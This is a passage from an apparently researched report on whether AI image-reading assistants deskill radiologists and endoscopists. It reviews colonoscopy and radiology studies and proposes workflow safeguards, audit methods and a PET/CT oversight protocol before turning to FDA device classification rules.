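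This is better evidence than the Polish study in one respect, because each doctor worked for a long period without the software both before and after using it. But it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The measure is also more subjective, because doctors estimated the size of each polyp by eye against an instrument. And the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case it gave them little reason to look less carefully.

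Individual doctors' results varied much more than the averages. Three of the experienced doctors did worse after the software was removed and three did better. Three of the inexperienced doctors did worse, but the final figures for two of them are based on 17 and 25 colonoscopies, and each of these two doctors found polyps in three patients.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to timing. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. If so, it looks more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. A brief loss could also have gone unnoticed in Norway, because the final figure averages all the examinations a doctor did after the removal, including those done after readjusting to unaided work.

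The Japanese results don't fit this explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covered three years at a single hospital. This was Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital, according to the abstract *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). Half of the examination rooms had detection software, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room, so they alternated between aided and unaided work, as in Poland. Yet their unaided detection did not decline.

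The researchers tracked each group's learning with a cumulative sum. In its simplest form, this is a running score that rises when a doctor finds an adenoma and falls when she doesn't, so a steady rise means she is beating the expected rate. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived got better at unaided colonoscopy, while those with lower rates showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

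The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls the study reassuring, but notes that the research team included developers of the software and that none of the doctors were beginners. (It also describes the fall in Poland as greatest among less experienced doctors, which is misleading because all 19 doctors there were highly experienced.) Over three years, doctors could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some loss of skill. The study had no group that never used the software, so it cannot separate this improvement from the software's effect.

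Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note from the same data that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, in two groups of 2,356 patients each. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

The Japanese team replies in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for a box on the screen to make much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. This explanation is more plausible, because experienced doctors seldom overlook a 2 cm cancer. But if the matching failed to balance the groups' risk of cancer, it may also have failed to balance their risk of adenomas, and the main result depends on that balance.

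Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors seem less likely than the Polish result alone did. They provide little evidence about readers who rely on an aid for years and rarely work without it, because the Polish and Japanese doctors kept practising unaided and the Norwegian doctors used the software for only one phase.

### Has anyone taken AI away from radiologists?

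No comparable radiology study is easy to find. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found no study outside colonoscopy of how doctors perform unaided after using AI routinely. The search was selective and missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may have missed a radiology study too.

The eye-tracking experiment by Belde and colleagues comes closest to showing a loss of unaided skill. Residents searched chest X-rays in a different order when they used AI, and kept doing so, at least briefly, after they stopped using it. But a different search order doesn't necessarily make a reading less accurate, and a short experiment can't show what happens after two years of daily use.

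In *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists' trust in AI, participants largely described deskilling as something they expected rather than had experienced. This isn't strong evidence that they have kept their skills, because a radiologist who always works with an AI assistant rarely sees how well she would do without it.

### Trainees who have never worked alone

Never-skilling, where a trainee never acquires the skill, could be a bigger problem than deskilling, because trainees lack the years of unaided searching that experienced radiologists can fall back on.

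Radiology residents learn by reading whole studies, most of which look largely normal. As an invented example, suppose a resident reads 500 chest CTs of 300 slices each during her training. She scrolls through 150,000 slices and sees thousands of vessels, scars and harmless dots. If an assistant shows her only five slices per scan, she sees 2,500, nearly all chosen because something on them stood out. She may become good at judging nodules that someone else has found, but she will have a poor idea of how much normal lungs vary and where small nodules are easy to miss. Nobody has tested what residents learn from such a selection.

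A resident would also lose the experience of being corrected. If she searches a scan, reports nothing and then hears from her supervisor that she scrolled past a nodule, she learns something about her own search. If the nodule is already on the screen when she opens the scan, she never finds out that she would have missed it. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise in precision medicine, describes a similar concern in the wider literature that people who delegate a task lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation.

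Elnaeem argues that ultrasound trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never acquire the unaided skill they need to recognise the AI's errors. However, Elnaeem notes that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

Most studies of trainees using AI measure only how well they perform with the software on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials published up to May 2026, compares detection with and without AI assistance. Trainees can perform well with AI without learning anything, so such comparisons do not show whether it teaches them or merely substitutes for a skill they lack.

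The inexperienced doctors in Norway mostly fit the substitution account. They found clearly more polyps with the software, but after adjustment the gain disappeared when they stopped using it. The software apparently spotted polyps for them while it was on, and they learned little from it, but it didn't make them worse. Trainees might be expected to improve anyway over the average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, so the flat result could conceal some learning that AI held back. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies.

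In the Japanese results, the doctors who improved in unaided work were already the better detectors, so the results don't suggest that detection software is a good way to teach the weaker ones.

Evidence from Poland is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors trained with detection software and doctors trained conventionally. The paper's full title indicates that the doctors trained with AI did better. This is the right comparison for never-skilling because it measures what doctors can do after training rather than how well they do with help. But the study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

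The Norwegian trial couldn't have detected never-skilling, because its inexperienced doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined. Colonoscopy trainees also have to steer the camera themselves even when the software is on, so they practise exposing the bowel even if they get little practice in noticing polyps. A radiology resident whose viewer assistant scrolls, selects and aligns images might get practice in neither part of the search.

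### Which viewer skills would fade?

A radiologist who always uses an assistant might forget which menu contains the fusion settings, but this hardly matters, because viewer menus change from time to time anyway and a colleague can show her the right button in a minute. She might also become slower at setting windows or linking two scans so that they scroll together. Her work would then take longer on a day when the assistant failed, but the lost skill wouldn't make her miss a tumour as long as she knew what she wanted to see.

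A radiologist's knowledge of what she wants to see is harder to replace than her clicking. She opens the soft-tissue window because the lung window hides the lymph nodes, scrolls back because a dot stopped where a vessel would have continued, or suspects that the liver has moved between the PET and the CT. She practises these judgements while she clicks, so an assistant designed only to save her the mouse work could also take away practice in searching.

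The colonoscopy studies are only loosely relevant to automating viewer steps, because the doctors still operated the camera themselves and AI only helped them spot polyps. If AI did cause the fall in detection rate in the Polish study, the doctors probably became less attentive or less thorough, since three months of normal camera work is unlikely to have made them clumsier. That would fit the view that automation puts skill at searching more at risk than skill at operating the viewer. This is a guess, because the detection rate doesn't distinguish polyps the doctors never brought into view from polyps that were in view but went unnoticed.

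This mechanism is better known in aviation. Budzyń and colleagues cite research on pilots in support of their result, and say that excessive automation has diminished manual flying skills. The autopilot takes over ordinary flying, where pilots would get most of their practice, but they still have to fly when it fails. They then need a rusty skill in a situation that is probably harder than usual. A radiologist could be in the same position if an assistant handled every routine scan and then stopped working on a night with three trauma patients.

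The comparison with pilots makes it plausible that radiologists lose skill in the same way, but does not prove it. Flying an aircraft by hand is a continuous physical task, unlike looking for a nodule. Radiologists would also be less likely than pilots to get a warning that their skill is needed. An alarm sounds when an autopilot disconnects, so the pilots know to take over. An assistant that leaves out a slice usually gives no such signal, so the radiologist has to decide for herself when to step in.

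### When losing a skill is acceptable

Some skills are worth giving up. Radiologists used to hang sheets of film on a light box, and few would want residents to practise this now. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models how AI will affect demand for radiologists, compares AI with picture archiving and communication systems, the digital systems that replaced film. These systems made radiologists much more productive without displacing them. The comparison concerns workload, so it does not show whether scrolling is also a skill worth giving up.

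Van de Sande and colleagues defend a version of this view. They compare medical AI with calculators and autopilots and argue that shifting skills to other tasks isn't harmful in itself. In their view it becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". Applied to viewer assistants, this suggests three conditions for letting a skill go:

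- The assistant is available nearly all the time, or the work can wait until it is.
- Its errors are rare.
- Someone can still recognise the errors that remain.

The earlier formula helps to show what the first two conditions require. Let $d$ be the share of scans that a department reads while the assistant is unavailable, and $\Delta u$ the fall in the reader's chance of finding a lesion by her own search. As before, $a$ is the chance that the assistant shows the lesion and $v$ the chance that she searches anyway when it doesn't. When the assistant is unavailable, she always has to search. The share of lesions lost through deskilling is then

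$$L = \Delta u\,[\,d + (1-d)(1-a)v\,]$$

Suppose deskilling has halved a radiologist's chance of finding a lesion unaided, from 0.8 to 0.4, and she always searches the scan herself. Suppose also that the assistant is unavailable for 2% of scans and shows 99% of lesions when it is working. Deskilling then makes her miss 1.2 more lesions in every 100, two-thirds of them while the assistant is down. She would still report about 93% of lesions overall, compared with 80% for a fully skilled reader who never had an assistant. Most departments would probably accept that, although patients scanned during an outage would do badly, and emergency scans can't wait for a repair.

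With an assistant that shows only 48% of lesions, the best localization score on lung PET/CT described earlier, a deskilled reader would miss about 21 more lesions in every 100 than if she had kept her skill. She would report about 66%, fewer than she could have found alone before she used the assistant. On these assumptions, a department that let the skill fade now in the hope of a better assistant later would do considerable harm in the meantime.

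Some viewer steps meet the second condition better than others. In the tests described earlier, models handled simple viewer commands almost perfectly, but they often failed to locate lung tumours or align two MRI examinations. So a department could fairly soon accept readers forgetting how to use the menus, but it would need much better evidence before accepting a loss of skill in searching images.

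The calculator comparison fails on the third condition. Someone who can't do long division can still notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too large, because making a rough estimate is a different skill. Some viewer steps can also be checked without the skill that was given up. A reader who has forgotten how to set the lung window can still see at a glance whether the assistant has set it. But a reader who has given up the skill of looking for nodules needs that same skill to notice that the assistant has left one out.

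If readers find more with AI than they used to find without it, it is reasonable to argue that only the result for patients matters. The Polish study doesn't support that premise, because detection with AI was no higher than unaided detection had been before AI was introduced. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, summarised the argument for looking only at results as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the opposing concern as the risk that an unsupervised AI repeats its own mistakes on a massive scale.

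In principle, not every radiologist has to keep every skill. A hospital could keep a few who practise unaided search, just as it needs only a few people who can repair its scanners. These radiologists could test the assistant, investigate missed cancers and teach residents. But a broken scanner usually stops working or produces visibly bad images, so staff know when to call for help. If the assistant leaves out a 5 mm lung nodule and the radiologist reading the scan can no longer find it herself, she has no reason to ask a specialist.

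## Which ways of working reduce over-reliance?

A radiologist who can still find a 5 mm nodule unaided will catch one that an assistant missed only if she looks for nodules herself. Her department can make this more likely by deciding when she sees the assistant's output and what she has to check before accepting it. The department also has to make sure she keeps using her skill and test whether it is declining.

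### Reading first and opening the assistant second

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes three uses of detection software. A concurrent reader shows its results while the radiologist interprets the images. A second reader shows them only after the radiologist has read the scan. With a first reader, the radiologist checks only the software's results, a use the guide describes as not yet licensed. A viewer assistant that opens a scan at five chosen slices becomes a first reader in practice if nobody examines the other slices.

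Reading first targets omission errors by ensuring that the radiologist searches the scan ($v$ = 1 in the earlier formula), and it keeps her search independent of the software. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that human readers can correct an AI's errors only when they don't make the same ones. A radiologist who starts from the assistant's slices is more likely to share its errors.

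*Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) compared showing radiologists CAD marks from the start with showing them the marks after their own reading. Sixteen experienced radiologists read colon CT scans from 102 patients both ways and also without CAD, with at least a month between readings.

| Method | Patients with polyps identified | Patients without polyps cleared | Polyps of 6 mm or more found |
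|---|---|---|---|
| No CAD | 57.5% | 91.0% | 51.0% |
| Marks from the start | 62.1% | 88.3% | 54.0% |
| Marks after own reading | 64.4% | 89.0% | 60.1% |

The improvement over unaided reading was statistically significant only when the marks came second. But the share of patients identified differed by just 2.3 percentage points between the two orders, which could easily be due to chance. The software's manufacturer ran the trials that supplied the data.

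The evidence for lung nodules is similar. Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, reviewed 17 studies, two of which directly compared reading the scan before seeing the AI's marks with seeing them from the start. Sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher when radiologists read first. Compared with unaided reading, reading first lengthened reporting by 11 to 26%, while showing the marks from the start shortened it by 11 to 30%. For a chest CT that takes 9.1 minutes unaided, as in the British lung screening trial, that means up to 2.4 minutes added or 2.7 minutes saved. Ewals and colleagues prefer showing the marks from the start because radiologists' schedules are full.

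A newer review, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), gives less certain estimates of the time. It estimates that reading each case before seeing the AI's marks adds 78 seconds, while showing the marks from the start saves 11 seconds. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the range for the second runs from 8 minutes saved to 8 minutes lost. Some software slows readers down. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), median reading time rose with AI from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior reader and from 89 to 103 seconds for a senior one.

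Radiologists also read first in MASAI, a large randomised screening trial described in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). They looked at each mammogram without CAD marks and then with them. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by almost half. However, the AI also decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist, so the trial can't show how much the reading order contributed.

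Doing the full search second can also work. In the British lung screening trial, radiologists checked a radiographer's list and then searched the scan. Requiring a full search may therefore matter more than whether it comes before or after the selection. Searching first does, however, prevent the reader from deciding, after seeing five convincing slices, that a full search is unnecessary.

### Recording a judgement before the output appears

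A radiologist who is behind schedule can open the scan, wait ten seconds and call up the selection. The viewer can prevent this by keeping the selection hidden until she has recorded her own findings. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they interrupt quick, habitual decisions and make people think about the case.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was wrong a quarter of the time. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, while the forcing designs required participants to either make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

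When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ clearly.

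Overall accuracy hardly changed (56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing). When the AI was right, accuracy estimated from these averages was about 72% with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. With forcing, participants apparently became more sceptical of good suggestions as well as bad ones.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The average differences were modest. Willingness to use the system was 3.6 out of 5 with the forcing designs and 3.8 without them, a difference that could be due to chance, and only the rating for complexity was clearly worse. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks. A department could therefore find that its most careful readers benefit from a forced check while the others click through it.

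In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. Those who answered first agreed with 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% for the others. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66%, against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94%, against 96%).

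Recording an answer first didn't take measurably longer. It partly protected the eight radiologists from bad advice, but it did so by making them ignore nearly all of the AI's advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept their answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

A viewer assistant used this way would lose much of its value, because a radiologist who has missed a nodule needs to take the assistant's slice seriously. One remedy is to have readers review only their disagreements with the AI, which *Who Goes First?* mentions as an alternative design. The viewer could compare the radiologist's recorded findings with the assistant's output and list only the differences, so that a missed nodule would not appear among a dozen slices that confirm what she already knows. For this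 comparison, she would need to record specific findings, such as "one enlarged node beside the windpipe", rather than just tick a box for "search complete".

The same paper suggests asking radiologists for written reasons when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding. This could backfire, because a tired radiologist could avoid writing a paragraph by agreeing with a click. Requiring the same short note whether they agree or disagree would be fairer.

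Telling readers that marks come from software is a simpler measure that seems to help with false alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the marks came from the AI, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. Across all the readings, they cleared 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. They also dismissed 13 correct marks from the AI. Labelling the assistant's selection may therefore make a radiologist more critical of the slices it contains without prompting her to look for slices it left out.

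### Showing the slices that nobody has viewed

To save time, a department may let readers start with the selection and then have them go through the rest of the scan. The CT colonography method described earlier works this way. *Single CT Appointment for Double Lung and Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports that an experienced radiologist needs 30 minutes on average for a screening examination of the colon, and that this method shortens the time substantially. The method requires a second look even when the first one finds nothing, unlike the rule in cervical screening.

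The viewer could play the slices that the assistant never received. For the former smoker, that means 270 of 300 slices. At ten slices a second, playing them once takes 27 seconds and playing them in each of two windows takes 54, plus the time the radiologist spends stopping and scrolling back to check dots.

Playing the stretches that the assistant hasn't seen works best when the assistant samples sparsely. If it received all 300 slices and overlooked the nodule, the viewer would have no unseen stretches to play. Tracking what the radiologist herself has displayed would be more useful. The viewer could mark on the scroll bar the slices that she hasn't opened in the soft-tissue window or that she scrolled past quickly. This needs no AI, and because the marks would change as she worked, they should be harder to ignore than a constant warning.

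Tracking displayed slices records only what was on the screen, and readers look closely at only part of each slice. It can therefore prevent only the most obvious omissions, such as never displaying the lung bases.

### Looking at the CT and the PET before accepting the overlay

The viewer can require the radiologist to look at the two scans separately before the fused image opens, to guard against the commission errors that a misaligned overlay can cause. The misregistration studies described earlier show that a reader can recognise such errors on unfused or uncorrected images, but they do not show that a compulsory glance would catch them.

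The glance is quick, but it will usually find nothing. Osman and colleagues found lesions that appeared in the wrong organ in 6 of 300 patients. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking 300 patients takes 150 minutes, or 25 minutes for each misplaced lesion, assuming that readers catch them all. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid a false diagnosis of lung or liver metastases. However, 49 of 50 checks would lead to no change, and readers would soon learn to click "confirm" without looking.

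The viewer can make over-reliance harder by prompting the radiologist to take a measurement. In the coronal view, she clicks on the top of the liver on the CT and then on the PET, and the software calculates the distance between the points. This requires her to look at both images and gives the department a number to audit. If the distance is large, the viewer opens the uncorrected PET next to the CT.

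Elnaeem recommends a similar check for automated ultrasound measurements. The sonographer confirms that the software placed its markers on the right anatomy and that the value is physically plausible, and measures again by hand if in doubt. On a PET/CT, the reader would check the edges of the lung tumour before accepting 33 mm as its diameter.

### When the assistant should give no answer

An assistant can also abstain, returning no fused image or key slice and displaying the reason. This too targets commission errors, because the reader can't over-rely on an overlay she doesn't see, but it takes the first decision away from her.

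The heart scans that Gould and colleagues studied give an idea of how much extra work abstention would create. If the software had withheld the result whenever the gap between the heart borders exceeded 6 mm, it would have abstained for 105 of the 259 patients. Of those 105, 97 had a false defect, compared with 6 (4%) of the remaining 154. Abstention would have removed most of the errors, but staff would have had to realign two scans in every five. In practice, the 6 mm limit would separate false defects less cleanly, because the researchers used the mismatch to decide which defects were false.

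A viewer assistant also needs a way to detect when it may have located the wrong spot. Conflicting outlines, as in the lung case described earlier, are one sign. A department could also have the software run each case three times and withhold the result if the chosen points lay more than 2 cm apart. This takes extra computing time but none of the radiologist's time. The check fails if all three runs make the same mistake, which may well happen because they use the same model.

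An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gives some reason to withhold a doubtful answer rather than show it with a warning. One of the ordinary designs they tested displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and participants did no better with this design than with the explanation alone. This was a single experiment with simulated advice on meals, so it doesn't settle the matter.

Any confidence cut-off for flagging findings will make those just above it look more certain than they are. In *Who Goes First?*, the AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48% of findings with a confidence of 60 to 65%, but only 20% of those with 55 to 59%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same for the two sets of findings, so the flag probably accounts for much of the difference. Radiologists who answered before seeing the output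 were less affected, reporting 40% and 25% respectively.

Abstention can't prevent most omissions. If the model doesn't detect a 5 mm nodule, it has no uncertain finding to abstain on. Readers who are used to the assistant abstaining on difficult scans might even take an ordinary selection as a sign that the scan is easy.

### Keeping unaided search in practice

Hospital managers are starting to ask which skills their staff must keep. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a discussion at a health summit in New York. Eric Poon of Duke Health said, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, was less concerned. He had once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery couldn't open an abdomen if something went wrong, but he said the techniques improved until they seldom needed to.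 Viewer assistants may improve in the same way, but until then someone has to be able to search a scan without them.

One option is to schedule some sessions without the assistant. If it saves 1.9 minutes per scan, as the radiographers' lists did, a session of 20 scans takes 38 minutes longer without it. If one session in ten is run this way, the average increase is about 4 minutes per session.

The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether alternating between aided and unaided work preserves skill. Among doctors who alternated, unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Unaided practice may also have to include feedback, because a radiologist can't learn from a miss she never hears about.

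Unaided sessions may also be unfair to patients, because those whose scans are read in one lose any benefit the assistant brings. The radiologist can avoid this by opening the assistant's selection after her own reading and before she signs the report, which also gives her feedback. In a department that always works this way, radiologists search every scan unaided first. The department then needs separate unaided sessions only for steps the assistant would otherwise do before the reading starts, such as choosing the series and aligning scans.

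### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a radiologist's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% after two years with an assistant. This doubles the number of cancers she misses, and her department would want to know. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using the usual 5% significance level, the number of positive cases it needs in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2)}{(0.9-0.8)^2} \approx 196$$

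The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the results would vary by chance at each level of sensitivity.

In breast screening, about 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer that readers can find, close to the rate in the MASAI control group. The department would therefore need about 40,000 readings before the change and another 40,000 after it. A radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year would need eight years to complete them, and the department would learn about many of the missed cancers only when they caused symptoms. Routine audit of one reader therefore can't show such a fall in time to act on it.

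The problem is worse for omissions, the errors that matter most here. If the assistant leaves out one cancer in ten, only 0.5 women per 1,000 have a cancer that the reader must catch without its help. The same calculation then gives about 400,000 readings per period.

Enriched test sets make up for the rarity of positive cases by including many more of them than ordinary work does. The UK's breast screening programme has such a scheme, PERFORMS, in which readers assess selected mammograms with known outcomes and compare their results with those of colleagues. A set of 200 cancers and 200 normal mammograms would be large enough to detect the fall, and a reader spending 30 seconds on each would finish in a little over three hours.

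For chest CT, the same 400 cases would take one radiologist 61 hours at 9.1 minutes each, which no department would allow. Twenty radiologists could instead read ten positive and ten normal scans each, which would take three hours per person. That would give 200 positive readings, enough to show roughly whether the department's average had fallen. Ten positive scans are too few to reliably detect even a fall from 90% to 50% in one radiologist, which takes about 17.

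Readers behave differently when many cases are positive. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that a higher share of cancers may unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold. Sossavi and colleagues used a set of 220 women with 95 cancers and reweighted the results to a prevalence of 0.6%. The expected recall rate was 16.8% when a radiologist had marked the mammograms first and 20.8% when the AI had. Reweighting corrects for the number of healthy women, but not for any extra suspicion readers had when assessing them. Results from a test set are therefore best compared with earlier results from an equally enriched set, not with daily practice.

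### Planting errors in the worklist

A radiologist reading a test set knows she is being tested, so the results measure $u$ from the earlier formula, the chance that her own search succeeds, but not $v$, the chance that she searches at all on a busy afternoon. To measure $v$, a department needs errors that appear unannounced in ordinary work.

Airports already test baggage screeners with software that inserts the image of a fictitious weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. This lets the airport measure how often each screener catches the weapons. It may also keep screeners from ending their searches too soon, because they see weapons more often.

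For a viewer assistant, a department could remove a correct slice from the selection or shift an overlay by 10 mm. It shouldn't add a fake tumour to a patient's images, because a copy could reach the archive or a surgeon. Removing a slice is safer because it leaves the original scan unchanged, and the viewer can restore the slice before the radiologist signs.

But radiologists often phone in urgent results before they finish the report, so a surgeon could act on a reading that still lacks the lesion omitted for the test. Emergency scans should therefore be exempt. Restoring the lesion at signing could also fail, a small risk that the hospital would have created deliberately. If readers miss 30% of planted omissions and the restoration fails once in 1,000 times, about one planted scan in 3,300 would produce a report with a lesion missing because of the test.

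Consent is also difficult. Readers can agree in advance to a scheme that plants errors at unknown times, provided they know who will see their results and whether a poor score could affect their jobs. Patients bear the risk and get no direct benefit. Asking each patient would be slow, and a notice in the waiting room barely counts as consent. If the risk is very low, an ethics committee could reasonably accept a public notice with the right to opt out, but it might equally decide that a safer method makes it unnecessary to plant errors in real cases.

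The safer method is to add archived scans to the worklist with the planted error already in place, because no current patient depends on the reading. Boone and colleagues used similar protections, working with anonymised stored scans from patients who had consented to research and keeping the results out of their care. Archived scans have to look current, with plausible names and referral letters, or readers will recognise them. The department also has to remove the finished reports before anyone acts on them.

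If one scan in 50 is a planted test scan, reading time rises by about 2%. A radiologist who reads 2,500 scans a year would see 50 test scans. If she caught 80% of them, the department would know her true catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank colleagues, but precise enough to identify someone who catches only half.

### A worked protocol for a PET/CT assistant

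The following protocol combines these arrangements and is untested as a whole. The added minutes are assumptions and count only the time beyond an ordinary unaided reading.

| Step | What happens | Error it targets | Added minutes (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | The assistant opens the series, sets the windows and links the older CT, but shows no key slices | None (saves handling) | 0 |
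| 2. Alignment | The radiologist clicks on the top of the liver on the CT and on the PET before the fused image opens | Commission: lesion in the wrong organ | 0.5 |
| 3. Abstention | If the gap exceeds 6 mm, the viewer withholds the fused image near the diaphragm, and she uses the CT and the uncorrected PET | Commission: misleading overlay | 5 in one scan out of ten |
| 4. Search | She searches the whole study, and the scroll bar marks slices that she has not displayed in each window | Omission | 0.5 |
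| 5. Record | She enters findings for the lungs, nodes, liver, adrenal glands and bones | Omission, and drifting towards the assistant's answer | 0.5 |
| 6. Comparison | The viewer lists the differences between her entries and the assistant's output, and she settles each one on the images | Her own misses and the assistant's errors | 1 |

The 6 mm limit comes from the heart scans and is only a starting point. A department would have to adjust it for other organs.

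In the former smoker's case, the two clicks on the liver are 10 mm apart, so the viewer withholds the overlay at the lung bases. As in the earlier example, the radiologist suspects that the second hot spot is in the liver and asks for an MRI. She then searches the chest and records the tumour, the enlarged node and the 5 mm nodule. The assistant's output includes the tumour and the statement "no lymph nodes involved". The viewer lists the node and the nodule as differences between the two sets of findings. The radiologist looks at both again and keeps her findings. If she had missed the nodule and the assistant had found it, it would have appeared on the same short list.

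The checks add 2.5 minutes to every scan and another 5 to one scan in ten, which averages 3 minutes per scan, or an hour for 20 scans. A saving like the 1.9 minutes from the radiographers' lists wouldn't cover that. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a vision-language model for CT that may save more. Radiologists' self-reported time for reading a scan and writing the report fell from 26 minutes to 13 with the model. They could copy the model's draft report, so much of the saving may have come from writing. If a quarter of the saving remained with the checks in place, the protocol would roughly break even. If less remained, the department would have to justify the assistant by the additional lesions it helps find rather than by time saved.

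The department would run the monitoring separately. Each radiologist would read 20 test scans a year, and one in 50 scans on her worklist would be an archived case with a planted omission. The department would repeat the test set after every major software update because an update can change how the software performs, as Elnaeem notes for ultrasound. If readers caught less than an agreed share of the planted omissions, say 70%, the department would switch off the key slices and keep only the set-up steps until the catch rate recovered.

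## What do laws and professional standards require of oversight?

A department that voluntarily adopts safeguards like those in the PET/CT protocol can also drop them when the worklist grows. Legal requirements depend first on how regulators classify the assistant. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers what the developer intends each function to do, so one assistant can fall under several rules at once.

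### From displaying a scan to finding a lesion

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices must meet general rules, class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, and class III devices need full premarket approval. Developers of class II imaging software usually submit a 510(k) notification, in which they argue that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

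In 2016, Congress removed some software functions from the definition of a device, including those that only store, transfer or display medical images. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Classification Regulations* (2021) updated the rules for image viewers to match. FDA continued to treat anything that processes an image, even windowing and zooming, as a device function.

The table matches the steps of a viewer assistant to these rules and to the current definitions in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The definitions predate viewer assistants driven by language models, so the matching is an interpretation.

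| What the assistant does | Closest US category |
|---|---|
| Displays a stored series | Not a device function |
| Sets the window, zooms, or shows a measurement that the reader drew | Simple image review (§ 892.2020) |
| Aligns PET with CT, outlines a structure, or measures it semi-automatically | Image management and processing (§ 892.2050) |
| Notifies clinicians that an urgent scan needs reading | Triage (§ 892.2080) |
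| Picks slices because they may show a lesion | Detection (§ 892.2070 or a related category) |
| Rates a lesion that someone has already found | Diagnosis (§ 892.2060) |
| Finds a tumour and describes its characteristics | Detection and diagnosis (§ 892.2090) |

A viewer assistant is doing detection when it picks a slice because the slice may show an abnormality. For example, an assistant that opens the slice at −84 mm because there may be a tumour there fits the definition of software intended to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention" to possible abnormalities. The phrase "in any other manner" means the definition applies even if the assistant never draws a box on the image. An assistant that is asked to find the level where the windpipe divides also analyses the image, but it is not looking for disease.

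eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* covers a separate function, rating a lesion that the radiologist has already found.

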